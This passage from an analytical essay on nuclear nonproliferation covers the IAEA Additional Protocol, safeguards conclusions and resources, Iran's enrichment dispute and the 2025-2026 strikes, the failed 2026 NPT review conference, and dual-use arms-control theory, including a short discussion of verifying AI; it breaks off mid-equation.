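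| Notice | 24 hours or a week for most visits | 24 hours, or two hours if they are already on the site |

Environmental sampling is the other major addition. Enrichment and reprocessing leave microscopic particles on walls and equipment, and a laboratory can tell from a cloth wipe whether somebody has handled uranium enriched beyond the level the state declared. The agency already took such samples at plants it inspected, and the Protocol lets it take them in the other places it can now enter.

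The states that negotiated the Protocol also limited inspectors' powers under it. Inspectors may not "mechanistically or systematically" check everything a state reports. They must give their reasons in writing, normally hear the state's explanation before asking for access, and visit during working hours. Constitutional limits were among the major issues in the talks, according to Rosenthal and colleagues, because some governments cannot simply order a private company to admit inspectors. For private research on enrichment or reprocessing, the state promises only "every reasonable effort" to obtain the information. Roberts reports 142 visits under the Protocol's access rules in 2010, compared with 1,750 ordinary inspections.

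South Korea's case provides some evidence that the wider declarations lead states to disclose secret work. In 2004, as it prepared its first report under the Protocol, it disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium four years earlier. A government that has decided to build a bomb would presumably be less forthcoming. Access to the whole Tuwaitha site would probably have exposed part of Iraq's programme. The work at Tarmiya would have been harder to expose, since inspectors would first have needed a reason to ask about the site. The Protocol also binds only states that accept it.

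### Why some states refuse

Brazil and Egypt argue that the Protocol is voluntary and that they already meet their treaty obligations. This is legally correct, although the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) treats the two agreements together as the current standard.

Brazil enriches its own uranium and is developing a nuclear-powered submarine. In 2004 it screened the centrifuges at its Resende plant from inspectors, citing commercial secrets, and the IAEA eventually settled for tracking the uranium through the pipes without seeing the machines in full. Brazil also points to the joint inspection system it runs with Argentina. In its 2008 defence strategy, it ruled out further restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. The nuclear powers decide for themselves which of the Protocol's measures to accept.

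Egypt's main objection is Israel. Egyptian governments have long refused to take on new obligations while their neighbour remains outside the NPT.

Both complaints about unequal treatment are fair, but refusing the Protocol does little to correct the inequality and leaves other countries less sure about Brazil and Egypt. In 2005 the IAEA reported that Egypt had failed to declare some past nuclear experiments, though they were small. Brazil's argument about trade secrets is weaker, because the Protocol lets a state shield sensitive equipment through managed access. Germany and Japan, which had worried most about secrets in the 1970s, have both accepted it.

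The fear that inspectors may carry information home can be an excuse, but it also has some basis. In 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the UN commission searching for Iraq's other weapons, a separate body from the IAEA, to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government.

A state also loses fairly little by refusing the Protocol. Egypt is buying four power reactors from Russia, and Saudi Arabia signed its nuclear agreement with Washington, both without having accepted it.

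### The conclusions for 2025

El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news report, gives the IAEA's findings for 2025, when it applied safeguards in 190 states. The IAEA can draw the "broader conclusion" that all of a state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use only if the state has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol.

| Type of agreement | States | The IAEA's conclusion |
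| --- | --- | --- |
| Comprehensive agreement and Protocol | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful use |
| Comprehensive agreement and Protocol | 63 | Declared material remained in peaceful use; checks for undeclared material continue |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 32 | Declared material remained in peaceful use |
| Comprehensive agreement only (Iran) | 1 | No conclusion on some of the material Iran had declared |
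| Comprehensive agreement with an outdated exemption | 11 | None |
| Agreement on particular items (India, Israel, Pakistan) | 3 | Those items remained in peaceful use |
| Voluntary agreement (the five recognised weapon states) | 5 | Selected material remained in peaceful use or left safeguards as the agreement allows |

The 11 states with no conclusion have an old version of the small quantities protocol, which the IAEA introduced in 1974 for countries with little or no nuclear material. The old version suspends most reporting and inspection. The Board decided in 2005 that this was a weakness and revised the protocol, but each state has to accept the change. The IAEA reported that Saudi Arabia gave up its old version only in 2024.

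Seventy-five of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements (41 percent) received the full conclusion, the same number as in 2024. The 63 states still under evaluation may be there for reasons other than suspicion. Some adopted the Protocol recently, and in Ukraine, according to the European Union, the war keeps inspectors from verifying some of the material. But outsiders cannot tell which evaluations are routine and which have run into problems, because the IAEA keeps what it learns about each state confidential. States tell inspectors more because of this confidentiality, and everyone else has to take the conclusions largely on trust.

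### More material, about the same number of inspectors

The agency's own figures show how the work has grown:

| | 2014–15 | Late 2010s | 2023 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Significant quantities under safeguards | 193,500 | 212,814 | 235,939 | – |
| Facilities and other locations | 1,300 | 1,314 | 1,367 | over 1,400 |
| Verifications in the field | over 2,700 | 3,011 | – | nearly 3,000 |
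| Safeguards staff | about 850 | 918, with contractors | 848 | – |
| Regular budget (€ million) | – | 138.6 | 162 | – |

The first column comes from an IAEA fact sheet (2015), the second from one hosted by the American Nuclear Society, and the 2023 figures from the IAEA. Material grew by 22 percent in about nine years, while the number of staff hardly changed. The regular budget rose by 17 percent between the late 2010s and 2023, but euro-area prices rose by about a fifth over roughly the same period. These figures predate the budget freeze for 2026 and 2027.

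These numbers somewhat overstate the strain, because much of the new material is plutonium in used fuel, which inspectors can seal and monitor cheaply. The IAEA Bulletin reported about 275 inspectors worldwide in 2022, fewer than the 1946 consultants expected a single enrichment plant to need.

The agency has responded partly by choosing where to look. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how staff list the routes by which a state could obtain material for a bomb and estimate how long each would take. Routes that would take two years or less get the most attention, especially if they involve enrichment or reprocessing. By mid-2025 the agency had applied the latest version of this method to 45 states that held the full conclusion. The expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell in almost all of them.

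This is a sensible way to spend a fixed budget, and it suits Iraq's case better than counting fuel at every reactor equally often. But the agency acknowledges that the work had to stay within existing resources, so it is unclear whether the risk analysis or the budget sets the number of visits. Roberts warned in 2012 that judging whole states could make inspection more political. A formula for each type of plant applies equally to every government, while a judgement about a country's possible routes to a bomb invites argument about motives.

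Inspectors also do more of their work remotely. The agency acquired 1,768 commercial satellite images in 2023 and more than 2,800 in 2025, when it was also running nearly 1,400 cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Satellites need no government's permission, but they cannot see inside a building. The agency can monitor the inside with cameras as long as the host government leaves them in place. Iran removed them from its centrifuge halls in 2025.

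## Iran and the right to enrich uranium

The dispute over whether Iran may run centrifuges at all began long before it took down the cameras. Iran joined the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state in 1970 and has had a standard safeguards agreement since 1974. Iranian governments hold that the treaty gives them a right to enrich uranium for reactor fuel, which American governments deny. The United States and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and again in a campaign that began in February 2026.

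### What Article IV covers

Iran bases its claim on Article IV, which recognises an inalienable right to the "production and use" of nuclear energy without discrimination. It counts enrichment as part of production, and the drafters excluded only work towards weapons. Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil all enrich uranium as non-weapon states. In 1968 William Foster, who ran the American arms control agency, told the Senate that enrichment for a peaceful programme would not violate the treaty as long as inspectors could safeguard it. The treaty's members agreed at their 2000 and 2010 review conferences that each country's fuel-cycle policies should be respected.

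Iran also has a practical reason to distrust foreign suppliers. The Shah lent France about a billion dollars and bought a stake in a French enrichment plant, but after the 1979 revolution Iran never received any enriched uranium from it. The German company that was building the Bushehr power plant left it unfinished.

The United States replies that Article IV does not mention enrichment, as Wendy Sherman, then its chief negotiator, told the Senate in 2013. Her statement was firmer than Washington's traditional silence on the point. On this reading, the right is to the benefits of nuclear energy, which a country can enjoy by buying fuel, and a treaty against the spread of weapons cannot have guaranteed every country the hardest step towards building one. In May 2025 President Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, went further, saying that the United States could not accept even 1 percent of an enrichment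 capability.

Even if the American reading is correct, it does not establish the ban on enrichment that Washington needs, because international law generally lets a state do what no rule forbids. It implies only that exporters may refuse to sell the equipment and that Washington may bargain over enrichment, as it did with Saudi Arabia, whose 2026 agreement leaves open a route to it.

Several European governments have in effect taken the middle view that the right exists but depends on compliance. In 1995 the treaty's members added Article III, on safeguards, to the conditions already attached to Article IV. On this reading, a state that has hidden nuclear work from inspectors must restore confidence before it enriches again. This seems the most persuasive of the three readings, because it explains why Japan may enrich and why Iran's case is different. But nobody wrote down who decides that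 a state has forfeited the right, or what would restore it. The IAEA's board can find a state in non-compliance, cut off aid and report it to the UN Security Council, but it cannot cancel a treaty right.

In 2006 the Security Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment. Under the UN Charter such orders override other treaties, so Iran was legally bound to stop whichever reading of Article IV was right. Whether those orders still apply is now disputed.

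### From Natanz to the 2015 agreement

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Building them in secret was not clearly a violation, since the rules that applied to Iran at the time required it to report a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. More seriously, inspectors learned in 2003 that Iran had worked on centrifuges in secret for eighteen years and had failed to declare imported uranium and small experiments with plutonium. The IAEA and Western governments believe Iran also had an organised weapons programme until 2003, which Iran denies.

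Britain, France and Germany persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment and to apply the Additional Protocol from December 2003. Both concessions had ended by February 2006. The IAEA's board then reported Iran to the Security Council, which passed six resolutions by 2010, most of which imposed sanctions. Iran kept expanding its enrichment program. In 2009 Western leaders exposed a second enrichment plant, under a mountain at Fordow, and in 2010 Iran began enriching to 20 percent for a research reactor in Tehran that makes medical isotopes. By 2013 Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges.

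The sanctions hurt Iran enough to bring it to serious talks, and the Obama administration accepted that some enrichment would continue. In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium and centrifuges in return for relief from sanctions. The table compares the main limits with Iran's position a decade later.

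| | 2015 agreement | June 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest enrichment | 3.67%, for 15 years | 60% |
| Enriched uranium | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride (about 203 kg of uranium), for 15 years | 9,875 kg of uranium |
| Centrifuges making enriched uranium | 5,060 first-generation machines, at Natanz only, for 10 years | Thousands of advanced machines as well, at Natanz and Fordow |
| Estimated breakout time | About a year | Probably less than a week |

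Breakout time is how long a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb (one "significant quantity") if it stopped hiding its intentions. American officials put it at two to three months before the agreement and wanted a year, so that other governments would have time to respond. The limits on centrifuges, stockpile and enrichment level were designed to work together. A first-generation centrifuge does a little under one separative work unit a year, so the 5,060 permitted would do about 4,500. Making one significant quantity from natural uranium takes about 5,400 units. The permitted stockpile would have supplied about 950 of those, leaving 4,450, or roughly a year's work for the centrifuges. If Iran had been free to stockpile more enriched uranium, or to enrich it further, the same centrifuges would have needed far less time.

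The same arithmetic weakens Iran's economic case. A capacity of 4,500 units is about 3 percent of what one large power reactor needs each year, and Iran's only working power reactor, at Bushehr, runs on Russian fuel. Iran answered that it had to start somewhere and that it planned to build an industrial plant later.

The agreement also widened inspection. Iran applied the Additional Protocol again, and the IAEA monitored centrifuge workshops and uranium mills as well as the enrichment plants. The negotiators did not settle whether Iran had a legal right to enrich. Iran enriched with the other six governments' consent, and the Security Council endorsed the agreement in Resolution 2231 while stating that it set no precedent for other states.

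Critics objected mainly to the expiry dates. President Obama conceded that breakout time would shrink almost to zero after about thirteen years, once Iran could run better machines. The centrifuge cap would have begun to lift around the start of 2026. Supporters answered that the wider inspections would last longer than the caps, and that a decade left plenty of time to negotiate a better agreement.

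### Withdrawal and 60 percent

President Trump left the agreement on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions, citing the expiry dates and the lack of any limit on Iran's missiles. IAEA inspectors had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. Iran kept to them for another year while the Europeans tried, and mostly failed, to protect its trade. It then began to break them one at a time. It exceeded the limits on its uranium stockpile and enrichment level in July 2019, and resumed enriching to 20 percent in January 2021. That April, days after an explosion at Natanz that Iran blamed on Israel, it started enriching to 60 percent.

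No power reactor in Iran needs uranium enriched to 60 percent. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021) reported that Iran had 17.7 kg of it by November 2021 and warned that the practical knowledge Iran was gaining could not be undone. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Racing to Expand Enrichment at Underground Plant, IAEA Report Shows* described how Iran also brought into use the advanced centrifuges that the 2015 nuclear agreement had barred from use in production. In the spring of 2025 the 60 percent stock was growing by about 40 kg a month, roughly one significant quantity.

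None of this proves that Iran had decided to build a bomb, and American intelligence agencies told Congress in March 2025 that it had not. But Iran was the only non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT to have enriched uranium to that level, and it had been cutting back inspections at the same time. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors.

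### June 2025 to December 2026

Talks between Washington and Tehran resumed in April 2025 and soon became stuck on whether Iran could enrich uranium at all. They were still under way on 12 June 2025, when the IAEA board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. The finding concerned Iran's failure since 2019 to explain nuclear material and activities at several undeclared locations, most of them connected with work from before 2003.

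Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, the same day. Inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that morning. The United States struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June, and the fighting stopped two days later. By the end of the month the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

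Grossi, the agency's director general, and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on 9 September on a procedure for resuming inspections. Inspectors returned to many of the undamaged facilities, as Grossi told the board in November (IAEA, 2025), but not to the bombed ones. Meanwhile, Britain, France and Germany used a clause in Resolution 2231 to restore the earlier UN resolutions, including the order to suspend enrichment. Under that clause, the sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not block their return. In September 2025 the Council did not vote to keep them lifted. When the board demanded on 20 November that Iran account for its uranium stock, Iran declared the Cairo agreement over.

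Iran disputes the restoration of the older resolutions. In a letter of 2 December 2026, reported in Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.'s report on expired resolution 2231* (2026), it argued that Resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October 2025 along with every measure made under it. The expiry does not help Iran much, because the older resolutions were restored about three weeks earlier and had no expiry date. Its better argument is that the Europeans had failed to deliver the promised benefits and so had no standing to use the restoration clause. Russia and China agree with Iran that the restoration was invalid.

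Early in 2026, satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The IAEA asked to inspect the complex, and Iran refused. Grossi attended indirect American-Iranian talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and the agency stopped its remaining inspections. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the IAEA's June report to its board, recorded damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz, severe damage to the heavy-water plant and a wrecked structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor. On 17 May a drone damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah nuclear power plant in the United Arab Emirates, and the plant had to use backup diesel generators. Radiation levels stayed normal,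 but the strike showed how vulnerable a civil reactor is in a regional war.

Heavy fighting eased in April, though the two sides were still exchanging strikes in November. Since February inspectors have worked only at Bushehr, starting with a visit on 1 to 3 June. On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight members abstaining. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China can veto its resolutions.

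### What the IAEA can still say

The agency's last solid figures describe 13 June 2025. They combine Iran's own declarations, earlier inspections and estimates from the plants' operating records.

| Enrichment level | Uranium (kg) |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 |
| Up to 60% | 440.9 |
| Other chemical forms, various levels | 834.4 |
| Total | 9,874.9 |

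The 440.9 kg contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities, with nearly all the enrichment work already done. This is consistent with Grossi's warning that the stock could be enough for up to ten bombs. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it.

Since then the agency has had no information from Iran about the material. In November 2026 Grossi reported that he could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of it, which is not a finding that it did, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The agency does not know where the uranium is, how much is left or what form it is in. It also does not know where the enrichment plant that Iran declared on the eve of the war is, or whether it holds nuclear material (Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)). Diplomats think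 the plant is in the bombed tunnel network at Isfahan.

The best guesses about where the stock is come from outside formal inspection. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (2025) reported that in November 2025 the IAEA still thought the stock had not left the sites where Iran kept it before the war, although inspectors had seen movement nearby. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reported that in June 2026 Grossi spoke of a "widespread impression" that it was still near Isfahan. An impression is weak evidence about material that inspectors should check every month.

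### Iran's reasons for refusing

Iran says it is keeping inspectors out because inspection is physically impossible at bombed sites and because it cannot resume normal monitoring while the United States threatens to attack again. In February it called ordinary safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" in those conditions. Its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said in late November that the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026)).

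Grossi answers that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. But he reminded the board on the first day of the war that, under resolutions of the agency's General Conference, attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate international law, and he has called such attacks unacceptable. The UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, cites the agency's view that no technical or safety problem now prevents access.

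Iran's argument justifies keeping inspectors out of a collapsed tunnel better than it justifies withholding reports, because Iran can report how much uranium it has and where without anyone entering Fordow. But an honest report would also show the United States and Israel what to bomb. The Soviet Union raised the same objection to inspection in 1946, and Iran has more evidence for it. Both bombing campaigns followed IAEA findings, the first within a day, although Israel must have planned an operation of that size long before the IAEA's board voted. In 2026 the State Department offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear work, and Iran complained that this could tempt inspectors to spy. Grossi promised to protect confidential information, but he cannot guarantee that Iran won't be attacked.

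### What the strikes achieved

President Trump said in June 2025 that the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. A leaked early assessment by American military intelligence put the delay at a few months, and the Pentagon soon raised the estimate to as much as two years. Grossi thought Iran could be enriching again within months. The estimates differ partly in what they measure. Rebuilding Natanz would take years, while installing a few hundred centrifuges at a new site might take much less time.

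The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known enrichment plants and the factories at Isfahan that convert uranium between gas, powder and metal. Israel also killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* noted that Iranian officials have said the country no longer enriches uranium because of the damage. If that is still true, the setback has lasted longer than the lowest estimate, though a second campaign contributed. Had Iran's stockpile of 60 percent uranium kept growing at the early 2025 rate, it could have increased by some 700 kg by now, and supporters of the strikes can fairly ask what else would have stopped it.

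The case against the strikes rests on Iran's enriched uranium, which probably survived. Because it is portable, it was the hardest part of the programme to destroy from the air. It was also the part inspectors knew best before the war, when they were at Iranian sites almost every day. The strikes removed much of Iran's capacity to make more, but they also ended the outside world's ability to count what already existed. The Institute for Science and International Security, which is usually very critical of Iran, describes a near-total loss of monitoring in its *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026).

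The strikes caused only part of that loss. The agency had been unable to count Iran's centrifuges since 2021, because Iran had shut it out of the workshops that made them. Iran also chose to pass the 2025 law and cancel the Cairo agreement. Still, the 440.9 kg was under regular inspection on 12 June 2025 and has not been since.

The effect of the strikes on Iran's ability to build a nuclear weapon depends on whether it has a working enrichment plant that nobody is monitoring. If it doesn't, the strikes caused a delay that could last for years. If it does, Iran needs very little further enrichment to produce weapons-grade uranium, and the strikes may have left it with the means to build a weapon and a stronger motive to do so. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq put far more people and money into a weapons programme that it hid from inspectors, though historians disagree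 about how much it would have done anyway. The second campaign against Iran, in 2026, is some evidence that Washington and Israel did not trust the results of the first.

In the first months of the 2015 agreement, Iran shipped out about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium and removed some 13,000 centrifuges under inspectors' watch. The agreement's limits were temporary, but inspectors could verify whether they were working. The strikes reached equipment that Iran would no longer have given up by agreement in 2025, but without the same certainty about the results.

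### The failed review conference

NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty. Diplomats from 130 states met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 but did not agree on a document. The 2015 and 2022 conferences also ended without one. The United States blocked the 2015 text over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and Russia blocked the 2022 text over references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant.

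The dispute over Iran began on the opening day, when the United States objected to Iran's nomination as one of 35 largely ceremonial vice presidents. Many Western states wanted the final document to express concern about the IAEA board's finding. Iran and others replied that two nuclear-armed states, one of which had never joined the treaty, had attacked the safeguarded facilities of a state without nuclear weapons.

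The eight-page final draft included a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats who spoke anonymously for the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) said the Americans insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and objected that the drafters had dropped an earlier condemnation of the strikes. The sentence adds nothing to Article II, which already binds Iran, so the argument was over whether the conference would criticise one side, both or neither. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, concluded that he did not have consensus and never put the text forward. He called Iran "a very important reason" but added that the difficulties involved more than one section.

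Slow progress on disarmament made any compromise harder. Many non-weapon states agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely in 1995 because the nuclear powers renewed their promise to disarm, and now think they gave up their leverage for very little. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, and China is expanding its arsenal. Governments that resent this are reluctant to single out Iran for breaking its side of the bargain. The United States and its allies reply, correctly, that slow disarmament does not excuse a breach of safeguards. But because of the resentment, they lose votes and cooperation they need to enforce the rules.

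Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". The failure has no legal effect, because the treaty remains in force without an agreed document, but in practice members lose a chance to settle what the treaty means, which they do at these conferences. The last agreed document dates from 2010, before Iran had made any uranium enriched to 60 percent, and members have not agreed since then on who may enrich and under what conditions.

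Debate in Tehran has moved on to leaving the treaty, which Article X allows on three months' notice. *Iran's NPT exit debate* (2026), published by the state broadcaster Press TV, reported growing calls to reconsider membership, including from the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the Supreme Leader. The Iranian news site Tabnak, reporting on an article by the former Iranian nuclear negotiator Hossein Mousavian, said that one member of parliament had called for a nuclear test in September and that another had said in October that ten draft bills on withdrawal were under review. Mousavian, who opposes leaving, accepts that the treaty's double standards are old and serious, but argues that announcing a withdrawal would invite another attack long before Iran had a weapon that could deter one.

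## What the cases share and where they differ

In all seven cases since 1946, governments put one aim first and something else paid for it.

| Case | Aim put first | What paid for it | Instrument | Result | Later correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1946 plan to the IAEA | Nonproliferation in 1946, promotion from 1953 | National programmes, then nonproliferation | International ownership, then inspection | Moscow refused ownership; most countries accepted inspection | NPT safeguards from 1970 |
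| US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) | Promotion | Reactor safety and nuclear security | One agency to promote and license | Weak rules, buried test results | Split in 1974, partly reversed since 2025 |
| India | Promotion | Nonproliferation | Sales under a promise of peaceful use | 1974 explosion | Export conditions, with an exemption for India in 2008 |
| Technical aid | Promotion | Nonproliferation (how much is disputed) | Free training and equipment | Useful projects, and a possible link between fuel-cycle aid and weapons | Somewhat better review of proposals |
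| Highly enriched uranium | Promotion | Nuclear security | Exported reactors and fuel | Bomb-usable fuel at weakly guarded sites | Conversion and removal since 1978 |
| Iraq | Promotion | Nonproliferation | Inspection of declared material | Secret programme missed until 1991 | Additional Protocol, 1997 |
| Iran | Nonproliferation | Promotion, then inspection itself | Sanctions, the 2015 agreement, air strikes | A stockpile nobody outside Iran can count | None yet |

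Promotion came first in five of the seven cases, and nuclear security came first in none. The two attempts to put nonproliferation first, in 1946 and with Iran, involved asking a government to give up something it was already building, which partly explains why they met the most determined resistance. The AEC fits the table least well, because promotion there mostly weakened reactor safety, which is not one of the three aims.

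### Four generalisations

This history suggests four generalisations: suppliers can gain control by offering benefits only while they have leverage; rules tighten after a failure; governments negotiate the line between permitted and forbidden activities; and security lags because it remains a national responsibility. The ratings below are judgements. The aims conflicted in all seven cases, so the cases can show where a generalisation fails but not how often it holds.

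| Case | Leverage | Tightening after failure | Negotiated line | Security lags because national |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1946 plan to the IAEA | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AEC | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| India | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Technical aid | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Highly enriched uranium | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Iraq | No | Yes | No | Not tested |
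| Iran | Yes | No | Yes | Not tested |

Leverage explains much of why controls succeeded or failed. Canada had little left to withhold once India had its reactor, and the Soviet Union replaced what Canada did withhold. Iran kept to the 2015 limits for only a year after the United States withdrew sanctions relief. In the 1950s, countries that could make their own nuclear material had no reason to let inspectors in. Iraq is the exception, because it admitted inspectors everywhere after losing a war, not in exchange for a benefit. The AEC had leverage through its licences but barely used it, because it wanted the reactors built. Congress similarly gave up leverage over isotope makers in 2005, and technical aid is usually too small to provide much leverage. To use leverage, a supplier must therefore be able to refuse a sale and willing to lose it.

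India and Iraq are the only cases in which rules clearly tightened after a failure, and it took both failures to make exporters demand full-scope safeguards. After the 1946 plan failed, governments settled for something weaker. Congress split the AEC after an oil embargo, although there had been no accident. The United States began converting research reactors when no one had built a bomb from stolen fuel, and the changes to technical aid followed critical audits, without proven misuse. In Iran, each recent breach has left inspectors with less access. Rules also loosen when a powerful government wants the trade or the alliance, as they did for India in 2008 and Saudi Arabia in 2026.

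Governments bargained over the line between permitted and forbidden activities in 1946, in the case of India's "peaceful" explosion and above all in Iran. Bargaining mattered less for reactor fuel, where the 20 percent threshold began as a technical judgement. AEC staff considered what existing plants could meet when they set the cooling criteria, and the IAEA approves aid case by case. Iraq is again the exception, because its secret weapons programme was illegal on every reading of the NPT. Governments had instead negotiated where inspectors could look.

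The explanation for weak security needs the most revision. It fits research reactors and the IAEA, whose members kept responsibility for guarding when they kept ownership. But the AEC belonged to one government with full authority over its own territory, and it still neglected the protection of bomb-usable material because other goals had stronger supporters. Security is also not always left to national governments, since exporters attach security conditions to their sales and the IAEA asks about security before it approves aid. But no one routinely checks security. The disputes in Iraq and Iran were about what the state itself might do, so they test this explanation very little.

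### Telling military from civil use

These patterns come from one technology, which may be unusual. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare it with others. They note that almost every weapon has some related civilian technology, so being dual-use cannot by itself explain why governments control some technologies and not others. They use two variables to explain the difference.

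Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civil use. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether the two uses require different development work, how owners deploy it for each use, and how quickly it can be switched from one use to the other. When distinguishability is low, governments need more information to catch cheating. Integration is how widely a technology is used in the armed forces and the economy. When integration is high, an inspector who comes to check one thing also sees many others.

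Agreements should be easiest where distinguishability is high and integration is low. If both are high, governments can often count weapons from a distance and avoid risky inspections, as they did with battleships in the 1920s. If both are low, they need inspections but can tolerate them. If distinguishability is low and integration is high, governments face what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone", where any inspection good enough to catch cheating would reveal too much.

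| Technology | Distinguishability | Military integration | Civil integration | Control so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear | Low | Low | Low | Treaty with inspectors |
| Chemical | Low | Low | High | Ban with inspectors |
| Biological (since 1953) | Low | Low | High | Ban without inspectors |
| AI | Low | High (expected) | High (expected) | No comparable treaty |

Nuclear technology has low distinguishability because the same enrichment plant can make fuel or bomb material. It also has few uses. Bombs serve a narrow set of missions and civil plants mostly make electricity. Both tend to be separate from other activities, so an inspector in a fuel factory learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials feared industrial espionage but raised no wider military concern. They even saw an advantage, since inspectors could show Moscow that West Germany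 was not building a bomb and so give it less reason to attack.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures, instead rates nuclear technology as separable into civil and military uses, because inspectors can measure enrichment levels. The two ratings are compatible, because someone inside a plant can tell 5 percent enriched uranium from 90 percent, but the building looks the same from outside in either case. An American official argued in 1967 that intelligence could often locate a facility but that only inspection could show what went on inside.

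A technology can also become easier or harder to regulate over time. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and asked to inspect Soviet launch sites, because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and pads for missiles and spacecraft. Moscow refused. By the early 1970s Soviet missiles sat in underground silos, while Soviet space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known pads, so Washington could drop the demand for inspections and sign limits on missiles. Satellites, by contrast, became harder to classify as military or civilian and more widely used, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

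Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 military technologies, some of them split into periods, which gave 29 cases. By their count, the evidence strongly supports the theory in 23 cases, moderately supports it in one, and is neutral in five. No case counts against it, but this is slightly weaker support than it seems because they judged both the technologies and the outcomes. Chemical and biological technology receive identical scores in the table above, yet Vaynman and Volpe put modern biology in the dead zone and chemicals outside it. Some other factor must explain the difference. It is likely quantity, since a chemical arsenal requires tonnes of material and a biological one can start from a small culture.

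They expect AI to fall in the dead zone, because the signs of military use would lie deep inside the software and armies and companies would both use the same systems widely. Two years later, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), they kept that view but suggested that leading states and firms could agree to keep military AI recognisable. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can check, whereas no test of an AI system's potential for harm has comparable standing.

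The computing hardware behind AI may be easier to monitor than the software. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places large training clusters between missiles and biology in how easily they can be monitored. A cluster of thousands of chips is an industrial site that needs power and cooling, so outsiders can find it. But the same cluster may serve a chatbot, an intelligence agency and a weapons laboratory, and a monitor would have to see a great deal to know which.

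### What inspection gives away

The 1946 talks failed partly because monitoring open enough to satisfy Washington looked dangerous to Moscow. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) built a general theory on that conflict. They argue that governments seldom limit weapons because inspections may reveal information that would help the other side win a war. In their view, fear of cheating cannot explain why such limits are rare, because a government can always prove its compliance by allowing inspections.

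In their model, one state could arm in secret and another wants to prevent it. A deal deters secret arming only if

δ·[λ + τ(1 − λ)]·S ≥ δ·λ·G − k

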